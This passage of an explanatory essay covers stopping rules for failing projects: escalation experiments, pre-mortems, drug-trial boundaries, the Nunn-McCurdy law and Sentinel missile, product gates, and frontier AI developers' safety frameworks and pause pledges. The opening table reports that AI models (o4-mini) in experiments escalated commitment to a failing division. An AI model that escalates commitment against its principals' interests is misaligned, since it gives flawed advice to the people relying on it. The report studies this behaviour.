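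| Single AI model | Barkett and colleagues | about $5 million of $20 million to the failing division | o4-mini, Staw's scenario |
| Two AI models as equals | Barkett and colleagues | 99.2% escalated, but with no definition and no comparison group | o4-mini, 251 runs |

The remedies with the best support among executives take part of the decision away from the person who started the project. But the experiments tested them on projects that were going badly, so a remedy that made people stop every project would also look like a success.

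An experiment that includes only products that go on to fail could show that a remedy doubles the rate at which managers stop them, even if the remedy loses money overall. Suppose 50 new products have a poor first year, and 30 of them would go on to fail while 20 would recover. Managers stop 40% of each kind. With the remedy they stop 80% of each kind, which adds 12 failures and 8 products that would have recovered. If stopping a failure saves $2 million and stopping a product that would have recovered forfeits $4 million, the remedy saves $24 million and forfeits $32 million, for a net loss of $8 million.

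A company can test a stopping rule before adopting it by applying it to its own finished projects. If a minimum of 60,000 cases sold in the first year would have stopped 17 products that lost money and 3 that made a profit, the company can compare the losses it would have avoided with the profits it would have given up. The calculation has to include products that managers stopped early, even though their later sales are unknown.

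## Pre-mortems: procedure and evidence

A company can check how well a stopping rule would have worked on its finished projects, but the next project may fail for new reasons. A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding such reasons before work begins. The team assumes that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised the exercise, and investment firms and contractors at American nuclear sites have since adopted it. In most experiments it lowers people's confidence in a plan, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they do.

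### The procedure

The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* sets out the steps from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) gives a similar account. The exercise takes about an hour.

1. The team members make sure they know the plan.
2. The leader announces that a crystal ball shows the project ending in complete, embarrassing failure, but does not show the cause.
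3. Each person takes about three minutes to write down, alone, every reason for the failure they can think of.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason, and someone records it where everyone can see, until the lists run out.
5. The team works on the two or three most serious reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are appearing.

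When a leader asks what might go wrong, anyone who answers seems to be doubting the plan. In a pre-mortem, people assume the plan has failed, so they can name causes without seeming to doubt it. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly in *Strategic decisions* that people can then show they are smart by finding problems, whereas they would normally do so by producing a good plan. Having people write their answers alone also prevents the first speaker from steering everyone else.

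McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated the need for pre-mortems in a 2022 class. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

Klein's best example comes from a project to give military planners new algorithms. A team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. But Klein chose this example, and he doesn't say how often pre-mortems turn up nothing useful.

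Koller and Lovallo advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the pre-mortem. Klein's 2007 version is less strict. The project manager reviews the list of warnings afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan, so the person with the most to defend decides which warnings matter.

### Turning a reason into a kill criterion

Klein's procedure ends with a better plan, so writing a kill criterion is an extra step. Suppose the company with the billing system had held a pre-mortem on the day it approved the project, and one member had written, "The system worked, but the biggest regions kept the old one, so we paid for both." The project manager would normally respond by talking to the regional directors. The company could also set a kill criterion by working out how many regions could keep the old system before the project was no longer worth continuing.

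Say the original budget was $80 million, with $50 million still to spend after the first year. The engineers expected to put the chance of a working system at 80% by then, and the equipment would sell for $5 million. The full saving of $100 million depended on every region closing its old system. If R is the saving, in millions, from the regions that agree to do so, the company should continue only if:

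0.8 × R − 50 > 5

R must be above 68.75, which the company could round up to 70. The criterion would then be:

> On December 31 of the first year, the internal audit department will add up the savings expected from the regions whose directors have signed a date for closing the old system. If the total is below $70 million, the finance director will order the company to stop the project and sell the equipment. Only the board may change the threshold or the audit date, by a written vote before that day.

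This has all five parts of a kill criterion, and it would apply a year and a half before the test on 10,000 accounts. But a director can sign a date and later ignore it, so the company might prefer to count regions that have already canceled their old support contracts.

Some of the reasons a pre-mortem produces don't convert as well into kill criteria. In a session at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had, in the imagined future, failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. A retirement is easy to observe but a poor reason to stop a sound project. It would work better as a yellow-light trigger, which calls for a review or a slower pace.

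### Where the 30% figure comes from

Advocates of the pre-mortem often say that it improves foresight by 30%. The figure goes back to a 1989 article by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein wrote that the three had found that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

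Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, they did not assess the quality of the reasons.

The number of reasons a team lists doesn't show how many are real threats. Suppose a team would normally list 10 reasons a project might fail, of which 4 are real threats, and a pre-mortem raises the total to 13. If the team's ability to identify threats correctly had risen by 30%, it would now have about 5 real ones. If the three extra reasons were all far-fetched, it would still have 4, and less time to deal with them.

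Mitchell, Russo and Pennington were more careful, writing that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision making" (quoted in FM magazine's *The premortem*). The stronger version has still spread into official guidance. EFCOG, an association of contractors at United States Department of Energy sites, relies on Klein's article when it tells project teams that the method increases their ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

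EFCOG members reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site for the group's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), and their data are again mostly counts. The sessions lasted about three hours and produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Among the projects that went on to compile a formal list of risks, 313 of the 425 listed risks (74%) came from the pre-mortem, and later reviews found the rest.

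These figures show that the exercise is quick and productive. They don't show that it is better than another method, because the pre-mortem came first and was counted as the source of every obvious risk. The later reviews still added 112 risks, with about the same mix of serious and minor ones. EFCOG did not report how many of the risks occurred, which is needed to test whether the foresight was correct.

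### Experiments on confidence and quality

In the first direct test, which Collins summarizes, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The researchers divided the students among five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after the pre-mortem as after either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group.

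A rise in confidence is reasonable if the solutions are good, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show how much confidence the plan deserved. The rebound also means that a team may regain much of its confidence by the end of the exercise.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott used a smaller problem. Their 53 students imagined an email from the university saying that a security breach might have occurred and that they had five days to change their passwords. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Afterwards, only the students who imagined failure differed significantly in confidence from those who did the unrelated task, and the effect was large (d = 0.81, about four-fifths of a standard deviation). In a follow-up with 43 students, groups did not lose more confidence than individuals, contrary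 to the researchers' prediction, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

A related earlier finding, that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly, has not held up as well. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried and failed to replicate it in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. Their students did not assume that failure was certain, so the result doesn't directly contradict the work on pre-mortems, but it is a reason not to treat the results of small student experiments as settled.

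The only experiment that came close to checking whether the reasons were correct used experienced staff. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, with each team trained in one of the two methods. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Faculty members who did not know which method a team had used then scored the results.

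The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the serious risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the scenario. This is better evidence for Klein's claim than the 1989 article, but the study had only about 20 teams (101 people) and one case. Gallop's dissertation reports that the pre-mortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that it was not superior in all of them.

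Results are more mixed when the alternative also makes people think about failure. In experiments at Michigan Technological University in 2017, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions people produced, though the kinds of reasons differed. When 82 other participants evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Much of this work comes from one group of researchers. Elizabeth Veinott ran the 2010 test with Klein, supervised the 2017 experiments, and worked with Keysor on the password study.

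### Blaming bad luck in advance

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a side effect of pre-mortems. Its co-author Annie Duke also devised a formula for kill criteria that combines a state and a date. The paper covers three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some imagined a bad outcome and listed reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine an outcome.

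Imagining a bad outcome reduced people's confidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. But it also led them to blame causes outside their control, such as weather or luck, more than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than other participants to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

Blaming luck isn't always a bias. People who predict basketball games don't influence who wins, so an injured player may be the most accurate explanation for a wrong guess. The result is more worrying for goals that depend on the person's own effort. The participants also worked alone on their own predictions, whereas Klein's exercise relies on colleagues, who may be willing to name the project manager's mistakes.

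If the effect does carry over to companies, it could weaken a kill criterion. A manager who has written "wet summer" on her list before launching a new drink has an excuse ready when the drink sells badly. The company could deal with this by deciding at the same meeting how wet a summer would have to be to count as an excuse, and who would judge.

A workplace test would help, and one may exist. Gandhi (2023) listed in her CV a paper with Duke and Schweitzer on the unintended consequences of debiasing, and noted that a final field experiment was in progress. Gandhi (2025) does not list the paper among her publications, working papers or selected research in progress.

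### From a warning to a decision

Teams that foresee a problem don't necessarily act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held a pre-mortem early in a year-long game project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels. Yet few teams simplified their plans. Because every team held a pre-mortem, the study can't show whether even fewer would have done so without one.

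Daniel Kahneman, who praised the pre-mortem as very useful and requiring few resources, similarly guessed in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that holding one on a plan about to be adopted "won't cause it to be abandoned", though people would probably improve the plan. Koller and Lovallo go further, saying that companies hold pre-mortems after deciding to proceed, to reduce risks rather than reopen the decision.

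Kahneman also said that executives resist nearly every procedure he suggests because it would open their judgment to question, but that they love the pre-mortem. They may love it because it leaves their decision in place.

There is even less evidence on whether pre-mortems help teams stop a project that is already failing. Klein claims that they make people who are overinvested in a project less reckless and teams more alert to early signs of trouble. However, no published experiment appears to have tested whether teams that held a pre-mortem were more likely to stop a failing project.

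The closest result comes from the 2017 experiments, in which teams drawn from 52 Army cadets worked on six short field exercises under time pressure. Teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they used a pre-mortem than when they used a standard military method of checking a plan, and they took no longer. If fixation meant sticking to an approach that wasn't working, this is a small sign of de-escalation. But the cadets had no large investment or public promise to defend.

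The pre-mortem does not seem to have had a prominent new test in 2025 or 2026. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The training was not a pre-mortem, but the result suggests that a company that only wants less overconfident forecasts may have a quicker way to get them.

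Klein has warned that organizations misuse the exercise. With Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who became finance professors, he wrote an unpublished 2019 paper about pre-mortems on Wall Street, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*. In *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an interview on the Capital Allocators podcast, the three discuss how to run a pre-mortem properly and when it falls short. A firm could easily weaken the exercise by departing from Klein's original instructions. If the leader asks what might go wrong, or lets people talk before they write, the session becomes the ordinary critique he meant to replace.

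Even a well-run pre-mortem doesn't oblige anyone to stop a project. If the regions that have agreed to close their old systems account for only $60 million of savings by December, the project can continue even if the team listed that problem in advance. The list may even reassure the project manager, since she can say that the team foresaw the problem and is working on it.

A pre-mortem might be more useful just before managers write their own stopping rules. The executives in Boulding and colleagues' experiments gained little from such rules, perhaps because they were too optimistic when they wrote them. Because a pre-mortem lowers confidence, holding one first might lead the manager of the new drink to set her minimum nearer to 60,000 cases than to 40,000. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some managers to hold a pre-mortem before they choose a minimum, then comparing the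 minimums the two groups set.

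## Kill criteria with an outside judge: drug trials, weapons programs and project gates

In Boulding and colleagues' experiments, executives escalated much less when somebody else had written the stopping rule. Drug trials, American weapons programs and companies' product development all use a version of this idea by having someone other than the project's manager check the results at set times. Sponsors of drug trials usually stop when the criterion calls for it, while the Pentagon usually continues, so comparing them helps show what makes people honor a kill criterion.

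### Repeated looks at a drug trial

A drug trial typically compares patients who receive a new drug with others who receive a placebo. Results arrive over months or years, so researchers can check them along the way. They summarize the gap between the groups as a z value, which is the gap divided by the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. If the drug has no effect, z will still fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, a risk of a false alarm that researchers conventionally accept.

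The 5% applies to a single look. Each extra look gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective. If the researchers look five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction, the risk of a false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. With ten looks the risk is about 19%, and a researcher who never stopped looking would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

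James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with explaining this problem, and its solution, in terms that doctors without statistical training could easily follow. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a boundary that many trials now use. It sets a very high bar at the first look and lowers it at each later one. With five looks, the z value needed to stop at look number k is:

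2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

| Look | Share of the data collected | z needed to stop | Chance of a gap this large from a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A useless drug has a 5% chance of crossing this boundary across all five looks combined. The last value is slightly above 1.96, and the trial needs only about 3% more patients than one with a single look. Early results come from few patients and swing widely, so the trial ends at the first look only if the result is overwhelming.

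### What a monitoring committee may do

In most large trials, an independent data monitoring committee compares the results with the boundary. The committee usually has a few doctors and at least one statistician, none with a financial stake in the drug. It meets in private and sees the results for each group, which the company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see until the end.

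The committee may recommend stopping the trial because the drug has clearly worked or because it is harming patients. It may also recommend stopping for futility, meaning the trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues. A futility rule is the closest of the three to a kill criterion.

The committee can only recommend, and the sponsor decides. But a sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop would later have to justify that to the regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. Most committees also treat the boundary as a guideline, so they may advise continuing after a result has crossed it, for instance to learn more about a side effect.

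The board of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which the American government funded, waited for strong evidence before recommending that the trial stop. The trial gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack, and the board planned to review the data seven times. At the second review, in 1979, z was above 1.96 but below the boundary of 3.86, so the trial continued. At the sixth, in October 1981, z was 2.82 and the boundary was 2.23. The board recommended stopping, and the trial ended nine months early. By then 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo. Waiting gave doctors much stronger evidence, but it left patients in the placebo group without the drug for two more years.

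Biogen's trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, led to a long dispute over stopping early. The company ran two large trials with the same design and planned to stop both if an interim analysis estimated that each had less than a 20% chance of success. In March 2019 both estimates fell below 20%, and Biogen stopped the trials. The analysis used data only up to December 2018. When the company added the later results, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, and the other showed no benefit.

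In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all. The Food and Drug Administration consulted 11 outside experts, and none voted that the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021 because it removed a protein suspected of contributing to the disease. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the drug.

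The futility calculation assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials. When the results diverged, the worse trial lowered the forecast for the better one. Supporters of the drug could therefore argue that the rule had stopped trials of a drug that worked. Critics could reply that when someone picks the better of two trials afterwards, its result is often due to luck. More data might have settled the question, but the trials that would have produced it had ended.

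### The Nunn-McCurdy law

In 1981 Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the Pentagon notify Congress whenever the cost of a major weapon grew beyond set limits. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The Senate passed the proposal 94 to 0, and Congress enacted a permanent version in 1982. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016) traces how Congress turned this reporting rule into something close to a kill criterion.

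The law sets limits on unit cost, the cost of developing and buying a weapon divided by the number of units. A critical breach occurs when unit cost rises at least 25% above the program's current estimate or 50% above its original one. Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006 because the Pentagon had been able to avoid a breach by adopting a new, higher estimate. The change put eleven programs that had not been in breach into the less serious category, which starts at 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original.

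Since 2009 a critical breach has also carried a presumption of termination. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary of Defense "shall terminate the program unless" he certifies five findings to Congress within 60 days of a required cost report:

- The program is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would meet the military's need acceptably.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new cost estimate reasonable.
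- The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers are able to control its costs.

A Secretary who keeps the program must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun and withdraw its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase of development or production. Until the program receives a new approval, the Pentagon may sign only the new contracts that the restructuring requires.

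Schwartz and O'Connor list 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and name three programs that the Pentagon canceled after such a breach: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of radios for ground vehicles. That is one cancellation for every eight breaches. This rate may be a little low, because some programs breached more than once and the Pentagon later ended others for reasons that included cost. Even so, the Pentagon has usually certified programs after a breach.

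The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) calls the process a "box-checking exercise" in its *Fact Sheet*. A low rate of cancellation doesn't prove this, because the law's measure of unit cost includes sunk costs. Suppose the Air Force plans 100 aircraft for $10 billion, including $4 billion for development, but development ends up costing $9 billion. The unit cost has risen from $100 million to $150 million, a critical breach, but each aircraft will still cost $60 million to build, as planned. If the aircraft were worth that much before, they are worth it now, and canceling them would waste the completed design. Of the 37 breaches of both kinds that Schwartz and O'Connor counted, 20 came during production, when most of the development money had already been spent.

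After a breach, the Pentagon must estimate the cost of finishing the program and the cost of alternatives. Those are the right figures for the decision, but the law sets a threshold only for unit cost, which managers can sometimes influence. The Marine Corps, for example, reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

The law might discourage overruns even if it rarely ends a program. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. But Schwartz and O'Connor found that few analysts credited the law with the improvement in costs, and the fall in breaches also reflects fewer new programs and tighter budgets. Certification has not reliably fixed the programs that survived it, either.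 A 2011 Government Accountability Office (GAO) review found that 18 of the 47 programs in breach since 1997 had breached more than once.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile kept in silos across the Great Plains since the 1970s. The Pentagon approved its development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach on January 18, 2024, according to the Department of Defense. By then the program was expected to cost about $160 billion, mainly because of the silos and launch centers, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

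William LaPlante, the Pentagon official in charge, told lawmakers during the review that he had not ruled out cancellation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MH-139 Suffers 'Critical' Cost Breach; Sentinel 'Halfway' Through Its Review* reported that Air Force leaders were meanwhile saying Sentinel must continue. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that the missile was too important to national security to cancel. It withdrew the 2020 approval, ordered a restructuring and put the new cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above the original estimate.

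Continuing Sentinel may well have been right, since the old missiles are wearing out and the Pentagon certified that no cheaper alternative would do. But the finding that the missile is essential to national security would be the same at $78 billion or $141 billion, so it doesn't depend on the cost growth that triggered the review. The decision set no price at which the Pentagon would give Sentinel up.

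The breach did lead to changes. The Air Force dropped its plan to reuse the existing silos and adopted a new design with all-new ones, according to Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month*. Although the law's wording suggests that a breach should stop a program, in practice a breach has served as a warning, or a "yellow light" in the language of environmental triggers.

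Work has continued while Sentinel waits for its new approval, which the Air Force promised by the end of 2026. In February 2026, GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not yet settled the software's design or delivery schedule. The first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028, and Minuteman III might have to serve until 2050, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). In September, engineers stacked an inert missile upright, and flights were now planned to begin in 2027, according to Stassis (2026) in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. But new cost figures were still not ready that month, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

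In August the Air Force also began building a 160,000-square-foot training center for Sentinel crews, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*. By December 2 it had agreed to start flight tests in 2027, according to Northrop Grumman, cited in a Russian-language Interfax report. The company says that more than 10,000 specialists and 500 suppliers now work on Sentinel. The Air Force had apparently still not announced the new approval. Whoever decides on it will be judging a program that is harder to stop than it was when the Pentagon withdrew the earlier approval.

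### Gates in product development

Many companies divide product development into stages and hold a meeting, called a gate, after each one. Robert Cooper, who popularized the method in the 1980s, wanted senior managers to decide at each gate whether to continue a project, stop it, pause it or send it back for more work. He has since complained that many companies hold these meetings but rarely stop a project once it is under way.

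Companies seldom publish the outcomes of their gate reviews, so it is hard to find a rate to compare with the Pentagon's one in eight. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using stopping rules to reduce escalation. If those teams are typical, many gates have a set date and a judge but no threshold for stopping the project.

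Liang's own experiments suggest that adding a threshold can backfire. In the first, 123 business students, many of them working professionals, decided whether to continue with an emission valve that had been on sale for two years. Its market share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. Some students read that the share had to be at least 25%, while the others read nothing about a minimum. Among the students who read about the minimum, 45 of 62 (72.6%) continued, compared with 31 of 61 (50.8%) among the others.

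Liang thinks this happened because the minimum became a goal in itself, which the students felt they had nearly reached. The rule made the most difference to students who had inherited the valve from someone else. Of these, 68.8% continued the project with the rule, compared with 35.5% without it, so a near miss removed much of the advantage of a new decision maker. When Liang repeated the experiment with a minimum of 10% and a share of 9.5%, the gap was smaller (60% against 42.9%) and could have been due to chance.

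The students may also have used the minimum to judge how bad the result was. Someone who knows that the company would accept 25% has more reason to think 23.75% is not a disaster than someone who knows only the original forecast. If the company sets its minimum at the point where stopping and continuing are worth the same, continuing a product just below it will lose only a little. But nobody in the experiment enforced the rule, and a company that accepts 23.75% one year will find it harder to reject 22% the next.

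### Stopping too soon

People can also give up on projects that are worth continuing. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people often set a mental budget for a purpose and quit once they have spent it, even when spending a little more would bring in more than it cost. In his account, they escalate mainly when they have no budget or can't easily track their spending.

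Suppose the company with the billing system had made its $80 million budget the kill criterion. It has spent the money and needs another $10 million to finish. By the rational test, finishing is worth $5 million more than stopping, so obeying the criterion would cost the company $5 million. Nunn-McCurdy is also a budget rule, and if every Secretary of Defense had enforced it strictly, the Pentagon would sometimes have made the same mistake with billions of dollars.

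Repeated checks add to the danger, just as repeated looks do in a drug trial. Suppose each gate has a 5% chance of stopping a good project because of a bad month or a faulty test. If the errors at different gates are unrelated, 23% of good projects will be stopped within five gates. A company can reduce the risk by stopping a project at the first gate only if the result is terrible, and applying the full standard at the last one. This limits the earlier advice to set a deadline before suppliers and politicians depend on a project. An early check is still useful, but a disappointing result should lead to another check instead of a cancellation.

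### Who may set the rule aside

The three kinds of rule differ less in what they contain than in who may make an exception.

| Part of the criterion | Drug trial | Weapons program | Product gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | gap between the patient groups | cost per unit, including money already spent | whatever the company chooses |
| Threshold | boundary fixed before the first look | 25% over the current estimate or 50% over the original | often a matter of judgment |
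| Date | scheduled looks | every quarter | end of each stage |
| Action | committee recommends stopping | termination, unless the Secretary certifies the program | stop, continue, pause or rework |
| Who decides | the sponsor, after independent advice | the Secretary of Defense | senior managers of the same company |

The monitoring committee is the more effective check, even though it can only advise while the law orders the Secretary to cancel the program. The committee sees the results first, so the sponsor can't prepare excuses or adjust the plan to suit them. A weapons program's own managers see rising costs before anyone else does, and up to 255 days can pass between the time a manager reasonably believes there is a critical breach and the time the Secretary certifies the program.

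The grounds for an exception differ too. A monitoring committee needs a reason from the trial itself to continue past its boundary, such as an unresolved side effect. The Secretary can rely on national security, which can't be disproved with a cost report. He also belongs to the department that wants the weapon, and Congress doesn't have to approve his certificate. At a product gate, the senior managers may have approved the project themselves, and they can drop a criterion without telling outsiders. The same would be true of an AI developer that judged its own compliance with its safety framework.

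The three institutions also differ in ways unrelated to how people wrote their rules. Patients may die if a harmful trial continues. A drug company that stops one trial usually has other drugs to test, while the United States has only one force of land-based nuclear missiles. With so many differences among only three institutions, nobody can say how much each feature contributes.

POGO wants Congress to require its own explicit approval before the Secretary can continue a program after a critical breach. The Pentagon would then no longer have the final say on its own programs. But members of Congress may not be impartial about Sentinel, because its 500 suppliers are spread across the country and many employ voters in the members' districts.

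## What AI developers have written down about stopping

The developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Because these frameworks are public, developers can't drop a criterion as quietly as managers at a product gate can. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, but it has since withdrawn that promise. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after one of its models crossed the highest threshold in it.

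### Three frameworks and the five parts

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* outlines the idea behind these documents. A company sets its risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

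METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared developers' safety policies several times. The early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three developers, all of which had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient. METR (2025) also listed plans to halt development among the policies' common elements.

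The table compares three frameworks against the five parts of a kill criterion. It covers version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | tests of dangerous abilities, summed up in regular risk reports | automated tests, then "deep dives" by experts if needed | "early warning" tests |
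| Threshold | described in words | "High" and "Critical" levels, described in words | "critical capability levels", described in words |
| Date | every few months | before each major release, and during development if the risk seems severe | at intervals, and before release |
| Action | add safeguards; hold back development only with a significant lead over rivals | High: no release without safeguards; Critical: "halt further development" | release only after a review finds the safety argument adequate |
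| Who decides | the company's leaders, with board oversight | the chief executive, whom the board may overrule | the company's own review bodies |

All three describe the threshold in words. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. People can disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones are "hardened". OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't list them, and a result above the mark only informs a "holistic judgment".

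One threshold, OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, does include a number. A model reaches it by speeding up research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if this continues for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. It calls this a lagging indicator, because the company would have been training models at that speed for months before anyone could confirm it.

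The instruction to halt also applies only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company can therefore lift the halt by writing the standard, even after a model has reached the threshold. In the billing example, this would be like stopping the project only until the company had decided what score counts as a pass. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but its own staff judge what is sufficient.

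OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive decides both whether a model may go ahead and whether to change the rule that would stop it.

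A stopping rule for an AI model could look like this invented one:

> Before each new stage of training, an outside evaluator will give the model 40 hacking tasks on well-defended test systems. If it completes more than 4 without help, or if the test does not take place, the developer will stop training the model within one day. Only the board may change these numbers, and only by a published vote before the test begins.

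Outsiders could check such a rule and calculate how often it would fail. If a model could do a fifth of all such tasks, and success on one task didn't affect success on another, it would have about an 8% chance of passing. The main objection is that a fixed number can become outdated. OpenAI regards any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it. A developer could allow for this by setting a low limit and repeating the test when better tools appear.

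### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped models into safety levels based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. The default was therefore to stop, as in the American law on weapons programs.

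The pledge always had exceptions. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In May 2025, days before releasing its first model under the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with extensive access who try to steal a model.

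Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think Anthropic would help anyone by stopping model training. The company also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the government regulation it had hoped for had not come.

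The first argument is serious because the value of stopping depends on what others do. Under the rational test, a pause that changes little about the world's risk is worth less. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge knowing that it might have to stop while they continued. As long as Anthropic's safeguards kept up, the pledge required little sacrifice and could help the company's reputation with employees, customers and governments.

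Chris Painter of METR told TIME he was concerned that danger could now grow gradually, without any moment that sets off an alarm. A threshold creates such a moment, even if it is set slightly too high or too low. When risk reports are published every few months, each can describe a model as a little more dangerous than the last, and no one report would require a decision to stop.

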